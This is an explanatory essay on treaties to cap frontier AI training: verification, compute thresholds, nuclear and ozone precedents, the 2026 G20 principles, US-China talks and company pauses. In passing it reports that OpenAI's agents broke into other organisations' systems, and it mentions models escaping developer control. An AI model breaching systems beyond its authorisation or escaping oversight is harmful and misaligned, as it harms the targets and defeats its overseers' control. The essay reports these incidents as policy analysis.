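The most direct check would be to test the other side's models. Belfield notes that independent evaluators may need access to the weights. Rival states would probably refuse, because the weights are the valuable part of a model. Unlike an inspector measuring a stock of plutonium, an inspector with access to the weights could leave with a copy of the model, perhaps on a portable drive.

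Weak security at the companies adds to the problem. RAND ranks protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a leading state's spies requires level 5. A company that could not keep out foreign spies would probably not want foreign personnel working on its premises, since some of them might be spies.

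Testing would also reveal what a model can do for an army or an intelligence service, and how close its developer is to the next advance. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that knowledge can increase the danger when competitors are close. Verifying nuclear warheads raised a similar problem. American and Russian scientists designed instruments to confirm that an object was a warhead without revealing its design, but no treaty has put them into regular use.

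A compute limit avoids much of this, because inspectors need to know only how much training took place, not what it produced. That is a good reason to base a first agreement on compute, even though compute is a rough measure of danger.

### Agencies, caps and conditional promises

Belfield proposes two bodies modelled on existing nuclear ones. One, an International AI Agency, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the agency would monitor whether national regulation met common standards. It would also promote research and the sharing of benefits, to give members something in return for accepting inspections. Belfield would build the agency from the existing network of national AI safety institutes, starting with joint model evaluations long before any inspections of data centres.

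The other body, a Secure Chips Agreement, would copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Only states whose regulation of frontier AI had been certified could import the most advanced chips, which would put pressure on states outside the agreement. Belfield thinks the chip supply chain is well suited to this because many steps in production depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

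The incentive works best on states that need foreign chips and can get them by joining. It is doubtful that China meets either condition. The United States withholds its best chips from China for security reasons, and the incentive would require selling them to China if it complied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200 chips while it tried to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The offer becomes less attractive as China replaces foreign chips with its own. Belfield also concedes that the scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms or distributed training let developers do without huge data centres.

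The draft treaties described earlier would go further and prohibit training above limits between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. A lower limit stops more models but is harder to verify. A run of 10^27 operations in a month takes about a million H100s, which no state could conceal, but a limit that high permits models well beyond most existing ones. A limit of 10^24 would stop far more models, but a run on 1,000 H100s could exceed it in a month. Any fixed limit will become outdated, so a treaty would also need a way to lower the limit without reopening negotiations.

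A state that fears being the only one to comply can make a conditional commitment, which binds it only once its rivals have joined. The state risks little by signing, because if a rival refuses, it doesn't have to hold back while that rival races ahead, which is the worst outcome for a cautious state. Rivals could still cheat after the agreement starts, so it would still need verification.

Much depends on the condition a treaty sets for entering into force. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. Several have not, so it is still not in force. An AI treaty that waited for every state with a data centre would probably not take effect either. One that counted only computing power might take effect without China, because the United States and its allies have enough to meet a two-thirds condition on their own. A workable condition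 would have to name both the United States and China, and perhaps a few other states.

### Two precedents

Supporters of a treaty often cite agreements on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer as proof that states can restrain themselves, but each case differs from frontier AI in its own way.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting gases | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gives a breach away | Nuclear material, large plants, test explosions | Gas that builds up in the atmosphere | Chips, power use, large sites |
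| Who has to agree | Nine armed states, and dozens that could build weapons | A few large producers at first, then every state | Mainly two states, with perhaps a dozen companies |
| Value of the activity | Very high for security | Modest once substitutes existed | Very high for security and the economy |

The NPT took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear-armed states, which promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they could have civilian nuclear technology under IAEA inspection. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, partly because of the treaty and partly because of alliances, cost and American pressure.

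IAEA inspectors have clear quantities to look for. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. For material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, it aims to detect a loss within about a month. An AI agency could set a similar target based on how fast a given number of chips can finish a forbidden training run. But as algorithms improve, the same number of chips can train a more capable model, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

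Nuclear inspections have also failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the outside world learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 war. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but states can decline to sign it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. In three months, about 32,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so a similar exit clause in an AI treaty would let a state leave legally and have a new model ready the day its obligations ended.

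A larger difficulty is that the NPT mainly restrained states that had no nuclear weapons, while the five that had them kept them. The United States and China might willingly sign a similar AI treaty, because it could stop other countries from building frontier models while the two of them kept racing each other.

Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer match. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to count them. A few hidden missiles would have gained either side little, since both could already destroy each other. A little cheating on AI limits gains a lot if a small lead is decisive, so the missile treaties are a more encouraging example if rivals can catch up within months.

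The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls gases that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It has ended almost all production of the substances it covers, and every UN member state has joined. It solved several problems that an AI treaty would also face.

The Montreal Protocol entered into force only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no state was bound until enough others had joined. Members had to restrict trade in the controlled gases with non-members, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply, and later a fund to help them pay. The first target was only to halve use of the main CFCs. Members could tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote, which bound all members without a new treaty, and they did so repeatedly as the science improved.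 An AI agreement could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold.

Detection was slower but reliable. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years' delay, but discovering a forbidden training run six years later would be useless. A training run also leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

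Low stakes contributed even more to the protocol's success. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell substitutes, and American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country took part. No country feared that a rival with more CFCs would defeat it. Narrow AI systems, for example in drug discovery, might replace some uses of a larger general model, but they would not satisfy a government that wants to stay ahead in everything. The protocol therefore offers good ideas for drafting a treaty, but it gives little reason to expect that the leading states would sign one.

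### From Bletchley to Chapel Hill

Governments have met regularly about AI since 2023 without agreeing on any limit. At Bletchley Park that November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold that each company would set for itself.

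After that the summits turned towards investment and access. The United States and Britain did not sign the closing statement in Paris in February 2025, although China did. What had been the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley was called the AI Impact Summit by the time it met in New Delhi in February 2026.

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is the clearest recent statement of what large economies will jointly support. Ministers of the G20, which includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, endorsed the American text in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where they can, limit new rules to problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and weigh the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". International cooperation is to be voluntary, and members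 should preserve their "national sovereignty" over how they govern technology.

The principles are non-binding, and G20 leaders were due to consider them for formal adoption at their December summit in Florida, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. It also says the text urges states to avoid creating new AI regulators. The official version also leans against new regulators, but it contains no such request and never mentions AI by name. A state could even argue that a frontier model that escapes its developer's control is a new problem that existing law can't handle, and so justifies a new rule. The principles don't forbid a cap, but they give a government that wants one no basis for asking other states to adopt it.

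Opinions at the meeting were more divided than the vote. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission supported innovation but warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis raised the need for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia advised governments to regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm. That advice would rule out nearly any limit on training, because such limits have to apply before harm occurs.

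### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the two leading states have gone a little further. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Both men also handle tariffs, which may help them strike bargains, but a limit on training would need the defence and intelligence agencies too.

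Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the American one says "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one says "AI". Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The difference is harmless in an announcement, but in a treaty banning superintelligence it would determine whether the ban covered a hypothetical technology or every chatbot.

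Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two countries could use such a channel, both would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share and assign technical staff to the work. No federal law in the United States requires such reports, so the US government could promise to tell China about accidents that companies have no duty to report.

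On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful because states that measure danger the same way can more easily agree on a limit later.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or what counts as a major action. Biden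 and Xi reached a similar but narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*). Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to chips.

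United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticised the "Regulation Sacrifice", suggested in Caixin on 24 November that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a common safeguard would still leave each state free to train models of any size.

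Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, given their relationship. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This fits the game models in which the state that is behind is less willing to pause. The results still have some value, since a modest agreement can come before a larger one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within months. But the crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, and nothing comparable has yet happened with AI.

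### What the company pauses show

Companies restricted training more than governments did in 2026, but only briefly. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI's broader pause in September and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks followed.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordination on pace is harder to start this way, because a company loses time by slowing down alone but loses little by admitting evaluators.

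The pauses disprove the strongest claim about competition, that it makes stopping impossible for any leading developer, but they don't show that a long stop is possible. If the American lead over China is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of it. The same delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. A company that delayed two or three more times while its rivals kept going could lose its lead.

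The companies also had reasons to pause that a competitor would understand. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a company that keeps training without fixing such a fault risks lawsuits, angry customers and stricter laws. During a pause, staff can continue other research, and the chips used for training can serve paying customers. No outside body confirmed how much work stopped, so a state relying on such a pause would be in the same position as a member of a treaty that has no inspectors.

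Amodei's evaluators, who would have a permanent place inside a laboratory, could confirm that a training run had not begun, and governments might later use the same arrangement for verification. Extending it to China would be much harder, because foreign evaluators would need permission from the state as well as the company.

Some of the most prominent warnings about AI have come without a pause in development. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that humanity could lose control to superintelligence and that researchers would have to leave the "default path", VOA reported. A company in a race has reason to say this, and can mean it, even if it intends to continue, because a rule that bound every company would put it at less of a disadvantage than acting alone.

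Critics say instead that the leaders want rules because the rules would protect them. Licences and audits cost a large company a small share of its budget but might put a small one out of business. Days before the Chapel Hill meeting, an account linked to Chinese state television made a similar complaint. According to Business Standard, the account accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology and singled out Anthropic for denying China its best models.

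The objection is stronger against some rules than others. Belfield argues that only a handful of companies can afford a frontier run, so a high compute threshold burdens no start-ups or universities. That stops being true once a fixed threshold begins to cover smaller firms. A licence that depends on costly paperwork favours companies that already have lawyers and a friendly regulator. A flat cap instead favours the leader's competitors, who can catch up while the leader has to stop at the cap. A cap below an incumbent's next model would hurt that incumbent, so asking for one is better evidence of real concern than asking for audits it already performs.
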